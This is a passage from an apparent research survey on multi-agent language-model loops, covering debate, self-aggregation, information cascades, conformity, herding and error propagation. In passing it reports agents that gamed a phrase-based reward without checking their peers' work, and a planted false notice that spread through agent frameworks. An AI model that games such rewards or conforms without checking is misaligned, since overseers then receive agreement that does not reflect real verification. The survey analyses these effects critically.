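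The 25% problem asks for the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. None of the model's 128 single attempts had solved it, so averaging them could not have produced the correct answer. In one chain, the model claimed a minimum of about 74.37. In the checking step, it calculated a total of about 70.07 from another point and rejected its answer. The correct total from that point is about 71.8, but this is still below 74.37, so the model was right to reject its answer. Its next solution was correct.

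Over all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 competition. Running 64 chains of 80 iterations takes a lot of computation, at 10,240 model calls per problem.

Results again varied widely between problems. Some chains settled within a few iterations, while those on the pentagon problem were still improving after 80. On three of the four unsolved problems, the share of correct solutions ended at 0.2% or less, too low for a vote to select a correct one.

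Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tried a stricter loop that accepts a solution after five approvals in a row from the model itself and stops without an answer after ten rejections in a row. It solved only two of the nine problems, because it often stopped too early and sometimes accepted a wrong solution. A model that approves a given wrong solution 80% of the time will approve it five times in a row in about a third of cases. The freer loop does not depend on any single verdict, as long as the checks lead to repairs often enough for correct solutions to win the vote.

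### Merging random subsets of solutions

Separate chains can't use one another's progress. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, let solutions mix, in a procedure modeled on evolution:

1. The model writes N solutions to a problem independently. These form the first population.
2. A program draws K different solutions from the population at random, and repeats the draw until it has N such subsets.
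3. For each subset, the model reads the problem and the K solutions and writes one improved solution. The N results replace the old population.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the population has gone through T steps. The final answer is one solution picked at random.

When N and K are both 1, this is a single model revising alone. The new solutions don't all depend on one summary, as the drafts in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* do, so a bad merge affects only one member of the next population.

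The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. The table compares the procedure with ten steps of solo revision and with a majority vote over 160 independent solutions.

| Task | Single attempt | Solo revision | Vote of 160 | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 math problems) | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (30 math problems) | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
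| LiveCodeBench (1,055 programming tasks) | 49.6% | 51.4% | n/a | 56.7% |
| Games (100 puzzles) | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Pattern recognition (100 puzzles) | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA (1,000 graduate-level questions) | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

Because the final answer is a random member of the population, the last column gives the accuracy of an average solution, without voting. On the AIME problems, it is 29 points higher than the first column, whereas the two would match if merging only reshuffled the answers. Solo revision accounts for only nine of those points. With a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, the procedure raised the score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8% to 59.3%.

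The exception is SuperGPQA, where the vote did slightly better. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which suits voting. The questions also depend heavily on remembered facts, and rereading a solution does little to help a model that never learned the fact it needs.

Merging can combine parts of several solutions. One problem was to find the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four candidate solutions included the fact that no multiple of 5 can end in 1, but only one included the fact that no even number can. The merged solution used both facts and, unlike any of the candidates, arranged the remaining divisors in a table.

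Still, the procedure seems mainly to spread correct answers that the population already contains. The researchers tracked how often at least one of the N solutions was right. This rate barely changed from step to step on the math problems and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points on the programming tasks. Average accuracy rose toward this rate, which is its upper limit. A larger population raises the limit because it is more likely to include a correct solution at the start, but correct solutions then need more steps to spread. With K fixed at 4, increasing the population from 16 to 32 solutions slightly lowered the AIME and game scores after ten steps.

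On the AIME problems, the researchers measured the variety of solutions by converting each one into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between vectors. Unexpectedly, variety rose sharply after the first merge and then declined steadily. After ten steps it was lower with K = 4 than with K = 2, because larger subsets mix the population faster. It was also lower in smaller populations. The measure covers the whole text of the reasoning, so the early rise doesn't necessarily mean that the final answers became more varied.

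Accuracy was rising during the later loss of variety, so that loss isn't collapse. Larger subsets, which reduced variety most, generally also gave better scores. Most of that improvement came from going from one solution to two, and subsets larger than three added little.

### When a correct minority grows

Suppose only one of the 16 solutions is correct. With K = 4, it appears in four of the 16 subsets on average, each time with three wrong solutions. Let s be the chance that merging such a subset produces the correct answer. If subsets with no correct solution never produce one, the next population contains 4s correct solutions on average, so s must exceed 1/4 for the expected number of correct solutions to increase.

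If the model copies one of the four candidates at random, the probability s that each new solution is correct is 1/4, and the expected number of correct solutions stays at one, as in a martingale. If it follows the majority and the three wrong candidates agree, s is zero and the correct answer disappears. If s is 0.6, the expected number grows to 2.4 in one step.

The same condition applies to any group whose members read one another's answers. Expected accuracy rises only if members adopt correct answers more often than they would by picking one of the group's answers at random. The loop therefore needs a signal that tracks correctness better than popularity does. A model merging math solutions, for example, can check the steps. Proposals for debate among agents differ mainly in which signal they rely on.

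### A theorem in favor of debate

Hu and colleagues rely on the content of the answers. In their model, a question can be understood through several "concepts", and one of these, the true concept, leads to the correct answer most often. In the gem puzzle, the true concept would be that the emeralds are twice the number of rubies, and a rival would be that one then subtracts 35 again. An agent that reads its peers' answers updates its belief in each concept θ by Bayes' rule:

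belief in θ ∝ P(question given θ) × P(θ) × the product of P(answer given θ) over all the answers it reads

A clear answer can therefore outweigh several vague ones. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between the two readings. Agent A's worked solution is eight times as likely under the true reading as under the false one, while B's and C's are each twice as likely under the false reading. The odds become 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 to 1, so the agent's belief in the true reading rises to 2/3, although two of the three answers are wrong. An agent that only counted answers would favor the false reading.

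The theorem that debate beats the first vote requires one such clear answer at the start. It also requires that every agent give each concept a nonzero initial probability, that the question be most likely under the true concept, and that the answers be independent once the concept is fixed.

These conditions don't guarantee the result. In the example, if B's and C's solutions are each four times as likely under the false reading, the odds become 8 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1 to 2, and belief in the true reading falls to 1/3. Three uninformative answers would have left it at 1/2, yet the proof ranks any set of answers that includes a good one above any set that doesn't. The proof also assumes that the first vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent, which ignores that voting can magnify a small lead. Independence is also doubtful after the first round, because by then all the agents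 have read the same texts.

The theorem is better read as a description of how debate could help than as proof that it does. Hu and colleagues tested groups of seven agents for up to ten rounds on tasks such as choosing the better of two responses. Debate did better than the first vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, worse in six and the same in one. Most differences were smaller than the reported margins of error. The largest was a drop from 81.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning questions.

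Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 0.8 to 4.1 points on each of the six tasks and was the most accurate single model on five of them. We would expect this if debate helps agents that can recognize a good argument, but one model that improved consistently is weak evidence.

On one benchmark, the agents in most groups were either all correct or all incorrect by the second round of debate. Groups also move toward one side in the urn model, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the agents were correcting errors.

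### Confidence and variety

Zhu and colleagues rely on how sure the agents are. They change the count model so that an answer adds its author's stated confidence to the matching count, instead of adding 1. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time and reports an average confidence of 0.8 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. The share of all confidence that goes to the correct answer is then

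(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48/0.68 ≈ 0.71

Each round moves the agents' expected belief part of the way from 0.60 toward 0.71. If the agents are equally confident whether right or wrong, the share is 0.60 instead of 0.71, and their expected belief stays the same from round to round, as in a martingale. If they are more confident when wrong, debate moves their expected belief away from the truth. The proof requires only that confidence scores be higher on average for correct answers, not that they be accurate probabilities.

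Confidence has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. A model could look well calibrated over a whole benchmark because it reports high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones. But if all five copies report 3 out of 10 on a hard question, their scores can't be used to tell which copy is right.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the agents in two stages, first to state confidence that matches their accuracy, and then to use their peers' confidence when revising. Training hardly changed how often a single answer was right. On a set of hard questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.8%.

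They also made the opening answers more varied. The program samples ten answers and keeps five, choosing as many different ones as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the five was right on 91% of questions, compared with 79% for five random samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 74% to 90%. Much of the gain comes from drawing ten samples instead of five, because ten are more likely to include a correct answer.

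Selecting samples for variety can weaken support for the right answer if agents only count how often each answer appears. Suppose eight of ten samples are right and the other two give different wrong answers. Five samples drawn at random contain four right answers on average, but five selected for variety include both wrong answers and only three right ones. When only one of the ten samples is right, selecting for variety helps because it always keeps that sample, while a random draw of five misses it half the time. Selection for variety gives rare answers more weight whether they are right or wrong, so the agents still have to recognize the right one. The accompanying theorem assumes that success does not become less likely as the number of distinct answers grows.

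The gains are modest but fairly consistent. Groups of five agents with both changes beat a majority vote by untrained agents in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models and eight question sets, some of them overlapping. Their average lead was about two and a half points, and the largest was seven, on formal logic. Groups with only the added variety beat the vote in 11 comparisons, and groups with only the confidence training did so in 15.

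Some of the lead could come from learning to combine answers, rather than from the reward for accurate confidence. To check, the researchers trained other agents to pick the best answer without that reward. With equally varied openings, the confidence-trained agents did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. So the confidence reward helped, though less than the comparison with the vote suggests.

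### Training agents to judge other solutions

Ordinary training rewards a model for solving problems, which is a different skill from picking the one good solution among several bad ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues address this by training models to judge conflicting solutions.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B only on problems. For another copy, half the training used problems with four candidate solutions, some or all of which could be wrong. They then ran both copies through ten steps of recursive self-aggregation.

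The copy trained only to solve problems did worse than the untrained model on four of five task sets. The copy also trained to combine solutions beat the first copy on all five, and clearly beat the untrained model on all but the AIME problems. It also improved on programming tasks, which its training had not included, so the skill of combining solutions seems to carry over to other subjects.

Rewarding agents for correct answers doesn't guarantee that they will use what they read. When Zhu and colleagues trained their agents, the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and confidence and gave only a final answer. The researchers then added a bonus for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". An agent can earn that bonus without checking its peers' work, so the phrases aren't evidence that it did.

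## The view that groups lock in early errors

On the fifth view, early answers have too much influence. Later agents build on them instead of checking them, so a mistake can survive when the group has the information to correct it. In the urn example, early luck persists because agents just count what they read. According to the economic theory behind this view, even agents who reason correctly can lock in an error.

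### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, describe an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to copy those who acted before them, regardless of their own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also sees all the earlier answers, but not the signals behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent tosses a coin.

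1. Agent 1 has only its own signal, so it follows it.
2. Agent 2 gives the same answer if its signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Agent 3 sees two answers. If they differ, they tell it nothing, and it is in the same position as agent 1. If they match, it gives that answer too, even when its own signal disagrees.

When agents 1 and 2 give the same answer, agent 3 does better to copy it than to follow its own signal. Agents 1 and 2 are both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. A matching pair is therefore right 0.595/0.79 ≈ 75% of the time, while a single signal is right 70% of the time. But agent 4 can't infer agent 3's signal from a copied answer, so it faces the same choice and also copies. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) describes the result as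 a freeze, in which further answers add no information.

In the other 21% of cases, agents 1 and 2 disagree and the process starts again with agent 3. Nearly every long chain ends in a cascade, and about 25% of these chains (0.195/0.79) settle on the wrong answer. If 11 agents with the same signals answered independently and voted, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Lengthening the chain to a thousand agents wouldn't help, because almost none of them would add information. If agents follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin when the evidence is balanced, the error rate falls to about 16%, which is still twice that of the vote.

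*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives a general condition for when an agent's signal can affect its answer. Let b be the probability that one of the answers is right, given everything the agents have said so far, and let q be the reliability of the next agent's signal. The signal affects the answer only if b lies between 1 − q and q. After a matching pair, b is 0.75, so an agent with q = 0.7 ignores its signal because b is outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent whose signal was right 90% of the time would still follow its own evidence.

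Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. The value of b stays at 0.75 no matter how many agents join, so if one of them published an opposing signal, b would drop to 0.57 and the next agent would use its own signal again.

### Which loops resemble a cascade

The closest match is a group chat or pipeline in which agents take turns and read a shared transcript. The second agent sees the first agent's answer before working on the problem, so it may never form an independent view.

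Du and colleagues' protocol avoids this because every agent writes a first answer before reading anyone else's. With 11 agents, all 11 signals are visible after one round, and an agent that adopted the majority answer would be wrong only 8% of the time. Agents in these loops also give reasons, which can carry more information than a bare answer. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 11 of their answers contain less information than 11 independent signals.

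Even when agents give their first answers simultaneously, the group can still lock in the opening majority's answer. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* reports 200 debates in which the opening majority was wrong 48 times. Debate corrected five of those errors but turned six of the 152 correct majorities wrong, so the group's accuracy hardly changed. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Control runs showed that most of this convergence came from agents reconsidering their answers and aligning with the answers they were shown, rather than from their peers' arguments.

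### Similar models and shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical reason for this persistence. They use the same Bayesian rule as Hu and colleagues, in which each answer an agent reads, even a repeated one, shifts its odds between the hidden concepts behind the question. Suppose an agent in the gem puzzle initially favors the correct reading by 20 to 1, and an answer of 560 is twice as likely under the false reading. After four peers answer 560, the agent still favors the correct reading by 20 to 16. After a fifth does, the odds are 20 to 32, and the agent favors the false reading.

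Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of matching answers grows, the next answer comes to depend only on the concept behind them. They also state a theorem that in a group of identical models, the probability that the most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as the group grows. Once a concept dominates, the agents' new answers all express it, which makes it look even more likely.

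A group can converge on a false concept as well as a true one. Estornell and Liu say that a model has a misconception if a false concept seems to explain more than half of the questions generated by the true concept better than the true one does. The more agents share the misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy in the final round. Adding agents is unlikely to help, because models with similar training data probably have the same misconceptions.

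Hu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same rule because they assume that one answer points clearly to the truth. Estornell and Liu's results about majorities hold only in the limit of many agents, and most debates have three to ten, so the theorems show a tendency rather than what any particular group will do.

To test whether models follow the majority, researchers showed them 11 answers and varied how many agreed. The larger the majority, the more often the model gave the majority's answer. Yet debates among six agents over ten rounds beat a single agent in 15 of 16 comparisons. The two results are compatible because following the majority improves the average agent's accuracy whenever most agents are right.

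They also tested three remedies together. A program keeps the answers that differ most from one another, keeps those most relevant to the question, and has a model list and correct the errors in each answer before the others read it. The combination was more accurate than ordinary debate in 24 of 28 comparisons, and the average gain over all 28 was about four percentage points. Some of the remedies made results worse when used alone. Mixing two models in ordinary debate was not a remedy, since no mixed group beat the better of the two corresponding single-model groups. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

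### When conformity outweighs noise

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets to ask when a slight individual bias becomes a group norm. Agents repeatedly choose between two options, A and B. Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. In simplified form, the balance changes as

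m(t+1) = tanh[(λ·z·m(t) + h) / T]

Here λ is conformity, the pull of each peer's choice, z is the number of peers each agent reads, and h is an agent's own leaning. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The function tanh is S-shaped. Near zero, its output nearly equals its input, and for large positive or negative inputs it levels off at 1 or −1.

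When agents have no individual leaning, each round multiplies a small imbalance by about λz/T. The imbalance dies out if this ratio is below 1 and grows until nearly everyone agrees if it is above 1. If each agent alone would choose A 51% of the time (h/T = 0.02), a group with a ratio of 0.5 settles at 52% choosing A, while in a group with a ratio of 2, about 98% choose A after eight rounds.

Above the threshold, the outcome also depends on the starting point. If only 45% of the same group happened to choose A at first, it would end with about 2% choosing A, against its members' own leaning. In the drift view, by contrast, the group moves toward the same target from either side. Okawa's h includes a leaning toward the correct answer in the same way as a bias, so strong conformity can also turn a slight tendency to be right into near-unanimity.

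Okawa tested 11 models on two tasks with no correct answer: choosing between two neutral symbols, and assigning jobs to a man or a woman, such as management or support work to John or Jane. At low temperatures, even a weak bias produced near-unanimity within a few rounds. Higher temperatures and sparser networks weakened the effect, as the equation predicts. In small groups the change was gradual rather than sudden, which the theory also predicts.

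The pattern held in more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios, and groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged pairs of chatbot answers. At temperatures below 0.5, the portfolio agents quickly converged on American stocks, and GPT-3.5 judges converged on favoring GPT-3.5's answers. Market-adjusted returns and agreement with human judges were also lower at these temperatures.

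But a low temperature makes agents alike even if they never interact. An agent that chooses A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 has odds of 1.5 to 1. At 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it chooses A 98% of the time. A bias that grows from round to round is therefore better evidence of conformity than a high final level, and Okawa reports such growth. It is harder to explain why GPT-4.1 Nano groups became nearly unanimous on the gender task at low temperatures, because Okawa's conformity estimates from that task were negative for the GPT models. If the estimates are right, the threshold can't explain this agreement.

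Okawa's main remedy is to mix agents. At a temperature of 1.2, as Okawa varied an artificial bias, the final balance ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups whose agents all used the same model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Giving agents different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the portfolio and judging tasks. Mixing probably helps partly because the models' biases cancel out, which wouldn't happen with a bias they all share.

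### Herding on songs

The cascade model predicts that identical groups can end up with different answers by chance. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using a setup modeled on a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. One at a time, agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

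For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents could not see one another's choices, and each song's share of recommendations served as the measure of its appeal. In eight others, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had already received. In the remaining eight, the agents also saw the list sorted by popularity.

Every model moved away from its independent choices when it saw the counts. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than the song's appeal did. This held for 12 models when the order was random. On average, the models moved further from their independent choices than people did, about nine times as far when the order was random and four times as far when the list was sorted.

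Human groups tended to recover from early errors. In 15 of 16 human worlds, popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among models with sorted lists, the average change was close to zero. Popularity still correlated positively with appeal in every population, so early luck distorted the outcome but did not fully determine it.

Models that do not reason at length before answering moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did. With sorted lists, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B was at more than eight times that level. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced herding, probably because agents can recommend only songs they have read, and popular titles then take up a smaller share of the available places. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce herding.

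The comparison with people is rough because people listened to music and downloaded it, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Choosing between songs also has no correct answer, and agents saw only counts, not reasons. The experiment is good evidence that early choices can persist among language models, but weaker evidence about loops in which agents can check one another's work.

### One false statement in a workflow

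Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. Every agent eventually did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. Making an agent a reviewer did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

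In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false statement reached every agent when it started with the coordinator. When it started with an ordinary worker, it reached only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

The researchers describe the spread with an equation like those for epidemics:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − the product of (1 − β·s_j(t)) over all agents j that i reads]

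Here s_i is the probability that agent i relies on the statement, β is the chance that one peer passes it on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. An error that starts small should grow if βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. Since ρ is 4 for five agents who all read one another but 0 for a one-way chain, the test predicts no growth in a chain. But when Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in a five-agent chain, it reached 92% of agents. The test is therefore a poor guide for pipelines, where each agent only has to pass an error along once.

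An agent that adopted the notice wasn't necessarily reasoning poorly either, since the notice came with its instructions and looked plausible. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, the claim rarely reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it got through in 46.7% of runs.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. Interventions at steps 2, 4 and 6 came after 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds' worth of contaminated text had accumulated. But that amount naturally grows with delay and doesn't measure how hard the agents were to correct.

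Their remedy checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims already confirmed, and returns any that contradict the confirmed claims to the sender for rewriting. Stricter settings check more of the uncertain claims against a knowledge base. The table shows averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim.

| Remedy | Final product free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
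|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 57,610 |

Blocking false claims was essential, because when the system checked claims but let the false ones through, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, about the same as with no protection. The result fits the cascade theory, in which new public evidence can restart learning but rereading the same transcript may add nothing. It also means the remedy depends on a reliable source to check against.

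### Do large models almost never correct an error?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, make the most extreme claim for lock-in. They report that agents built on models of 70 billion parameters or more agree over 99.9% of the time and correct under 0.1% of errors. Agents built on small models agree about 90% of the time and correct about 20% of errors. They conclude that deliberation among large models is largely an illusion.

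The evidence is much narrower than the claim. The large models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024. The task was to approve or deny 5,760 artificial credit applications, which covered every combination of six attributes, including income, age and credit score. Four agents with different roles, including a risk manager and a consumer advocate, decided in turn, each after reading all the earlier decisions and reasons.

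Bajaj and colleagues do not define "agreement" or "error correction". They also write that they are not trying to establish a single correct lending rule, and without one it is unclear what counts as an error. If both figures are shares of all decisions, the error-correction figure adds little to the agreement figure, since agents that agree 99.9% of the time can overturn at most 0.1% of decisions. Agreement also does not show that agents copied one another, because they read the same application and might have reached the same decision alone. The researchers had the four roles decide separately in another condition, but they report its approval rates and not how often the roles agreed.

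Their evidence on the order of the agents is stronger. With the same roles, Llama 3.1 70B approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of the same applications, depending only on the order in which the four agents went. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first. Order mattered less for this model than for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose approvals ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that scale strengthens lock-in. Hashemi and colleagues' results also go against that argument, since the models among their 13 that scored higher on a general capability index tended to herd less.

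### When following others is reasonable

Defenders of deference can point out that copying is often the best choice. In the worked chain, an agent that joins a cascade is right 75% of the time instead of 70%. If the first agent's signal were right 90% of the time, a second agent with a contrary 70% signal should follow it, because the odds would favor the first agent by almost 4 to 1. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that learning from others can combine information efficiently as well as block it.

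Each agent gains a little accuracy by copying, but the group loses the 92% accuracy that a vote of 11 independent agents would have. This harms whoever relies on the group's final answer. A designer can avoid most of this conflict between individual and group accuracy by collecting the first answers before any agent reads the others.

The defense also depends on agents following others because the others are likely to be right. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes this from conforming to avoid conflict or gain acceptance, which, according to its title, models also do. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), Qu, Fu and Hu conclude that peers lead models into errors more easily than out of them. Hao and colleagues' agents did make more helpful switches than harmful ones, but the difference was small considering that they were supposedly following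 better-informed peers.

To defer sensibly, agents also need information about how reliable their peers are and whether those peers' evidence is independent. Five matching answers from copies of one model may all contain the same mistake. An agent that ran a program to test its answer should outweigh several that only read the code, but the others can give it that weight only if they can see that it ran the test.

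## Do opening opinions, the network or the model decide where a group ends?

If agents average their opinions, their opening opinions and the weight they give one another would be enough to predict where the group ends, whichever language model they run on. If loops drift, predicting the outcome would require knowing the model and the topic instead, and two groups with opposite opening opinions should end in the same place. If groups lock in early errors, the same group could end in different places on different runs.

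Many experiments can't distinguish between these predictions because the agents write their own first answers. If a model favors one answer, its copies tend to start near it, so a pull back toward their first answers looks almost the same as a pull toward the model's favored one. This may be one reason why anchored averaging fitted discussions of exam and commonsense questions so closely. A better test assigns agents opening opinions that the model would not have chosen. Even this can fail, since Brockers and colleagues found that some agents had abandoned an extreme assigned opinion before the discussion began.

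### Speed follows the network, but the final opinion does not

Yazici and colleagues set up groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and assigned each agent an opening position for, against or neutral on one of eight topics, including vaping, gene editing and remote work. They told "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%, with the rest shared equally among the agents they could read. Because every weight is known in advance, the averaging model gives an exact forecast of the group's speed of convergence and final opinion.

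The speed was right. In the bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 over 80 rounds, closely following an exponential curve. The averaging model predicts that disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Across some 110 discussions with different networks and weights, the measured halving times stayed close to this formula.

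The final opinions differed from the forecast by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast picked the right category 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers drew each agent's opening opinion at random, so the 20 openings nearly cancel out. If all agents had equal influence, the forecast would usually fall within about 0.1 of the middle of the scale. The large errors therefore show that groups left the middle, but not how much different openings would have changed the result. The runs that began with a large majority on one side are better evidence that the topic matters, because some groups that began with a large majority in favor of bitcoin abandoned that position.

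The match on speed also depends on the prompts. In 108 further runs, the researchers kept the two kinds of agent but removed the numerical weights from their instructions. The final standard deviation averaged 0.165, about twice the 0.083 in the runs with stated weights. Part of the convergence therefore came from an instruction to average, which most summarize-and-revise loops don't include.

### How a weak pull can decide the outcome

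A weak pull toward one opinion would explain why the speed was right and the destination wrong. Suppose that in each round the agents average as before and then all move a share k of the way toward the same favored opinion a:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·W x(t) + k·a

The pull adds the same amount to every agent's opinion, so it can't create disagreement. Each round, the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement is multiplied by (1 − k)·λ₂. The distance between the group's influence-weighted mean and the favored opinion is multiplied by 1 − k, so it shrinks more slowly than the disagreement does.

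With λ₂ = 0.8 and k = 0.05, disagreement halves in 2.5 rounds, compared with 3.1 without the pull, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After 10 rounds only 6% of the disagreement remains, but the mean still has 60% of its distance to go, so the agents nearly agree long before their shared opinion settles. After 80 rounds less than 2% of the distance is left, and the opening opinions hardly matter.

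Which view looks right can therefore depend on how long the discussion lasts. After three rounds, the same group would still be 86% as far from the favored opinion as when it started, and an observer would conclude that the opening opinions had decided the outcome. Most debates among agents last between two and ten rounds.

### Which ingredients improve the forecast

Probine and colleagues compared eight formulas to see which factors matter. Some left out the pull toward a favored opinion, some left out the influence of other agents, and some included stubbornness, a preference for similar opinions, or both.

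Adding stubbornness to the formula hardly helped, and neither did adding a preference for similar opinions. This preference, a gradual version of bounded confidence, multiplies the weight on a peer by e^(−γd), where d is the distance between the two opinions and γ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. Including the preference changed the errors by a few percent at most, and by no measurable amount once the formula also included a pull toward a favored opinion.

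Adding the pull reduced the error in the predicted mean by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3, but made little difference to the error in the predicted variance. The pull therefore improves forecasts of where the center of a group will go much more than forecasts of how far apart the agents will remain.

| Model and topic | Weight on other agents | Weight on favored opinion | Favored opinion (−1 to 1) |
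|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate change | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1, climate change | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, climate change | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

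Nearly all the remaining weight is on the agent's own current opinion, which affects only how quickly it moves.

These numbers also show how much the openings count in the long run. If s is the weight on an agent's own opening, k the weight on the favored opinion a, and m₀ the influence-weighted mean of the openings, then the group's weighted mean settles at

(s·m₀ + k·a) / (s + k)

if we ignore the preference for similar opinions. The share that belongs to the openings, s/(s + k), is at most 12% in the nine combinations and below 7% in seven of them. The weight on other agents doesn't appear in the formula at all. Who reads whom can only change which openings count for more within that small share.

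A formula in which agents never influence one another did surprisingly well, giving the best forecast of the mean or the whole distribution of opinions for several combinations. This is easy to understand for Llama 3.1 agents, which gave one another very little weight. But Gemma 3 agents gave others ten times as much weight on gun control as on vaccines, so a test on one topic can't establish how responsive a model is to its peers.

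In another test, Probine and colleagues kept the network fixed and estimated a separate weight for every link. This slightly improved the fit to the training discussions. On new discussions, the error in the mean fell from 0.207 to 0.192 for Gemma 3 on vaccines but rose from 0.249 to 0.310 for Llama 3.1 on climate change. Knowing who could read whom was enough for forecasting. All these comparisons use little data, with eight test discussions of about ten time steps for each combination in the main experiment and twelve for each fixed network.

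### Hidden anchors

Probine and colleagues assume that all copies of a model favor the same opinion on a topic. Pokharel and Dantu let each agent have its own favored opinion, which they call a hidden anchor because a researcher has to infer it from the agent's movements. If agent i reads only agent j, its next opinion is

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α·(x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + β_i·(b_i − x_i(t))

Here b_i is the hidden anchor, β_i is the strength of its pull, and α is the strength of the peer's pull. This is plain averaging if β_i = 0, and anchored averaging if b_i equals the agent's opening opinion.

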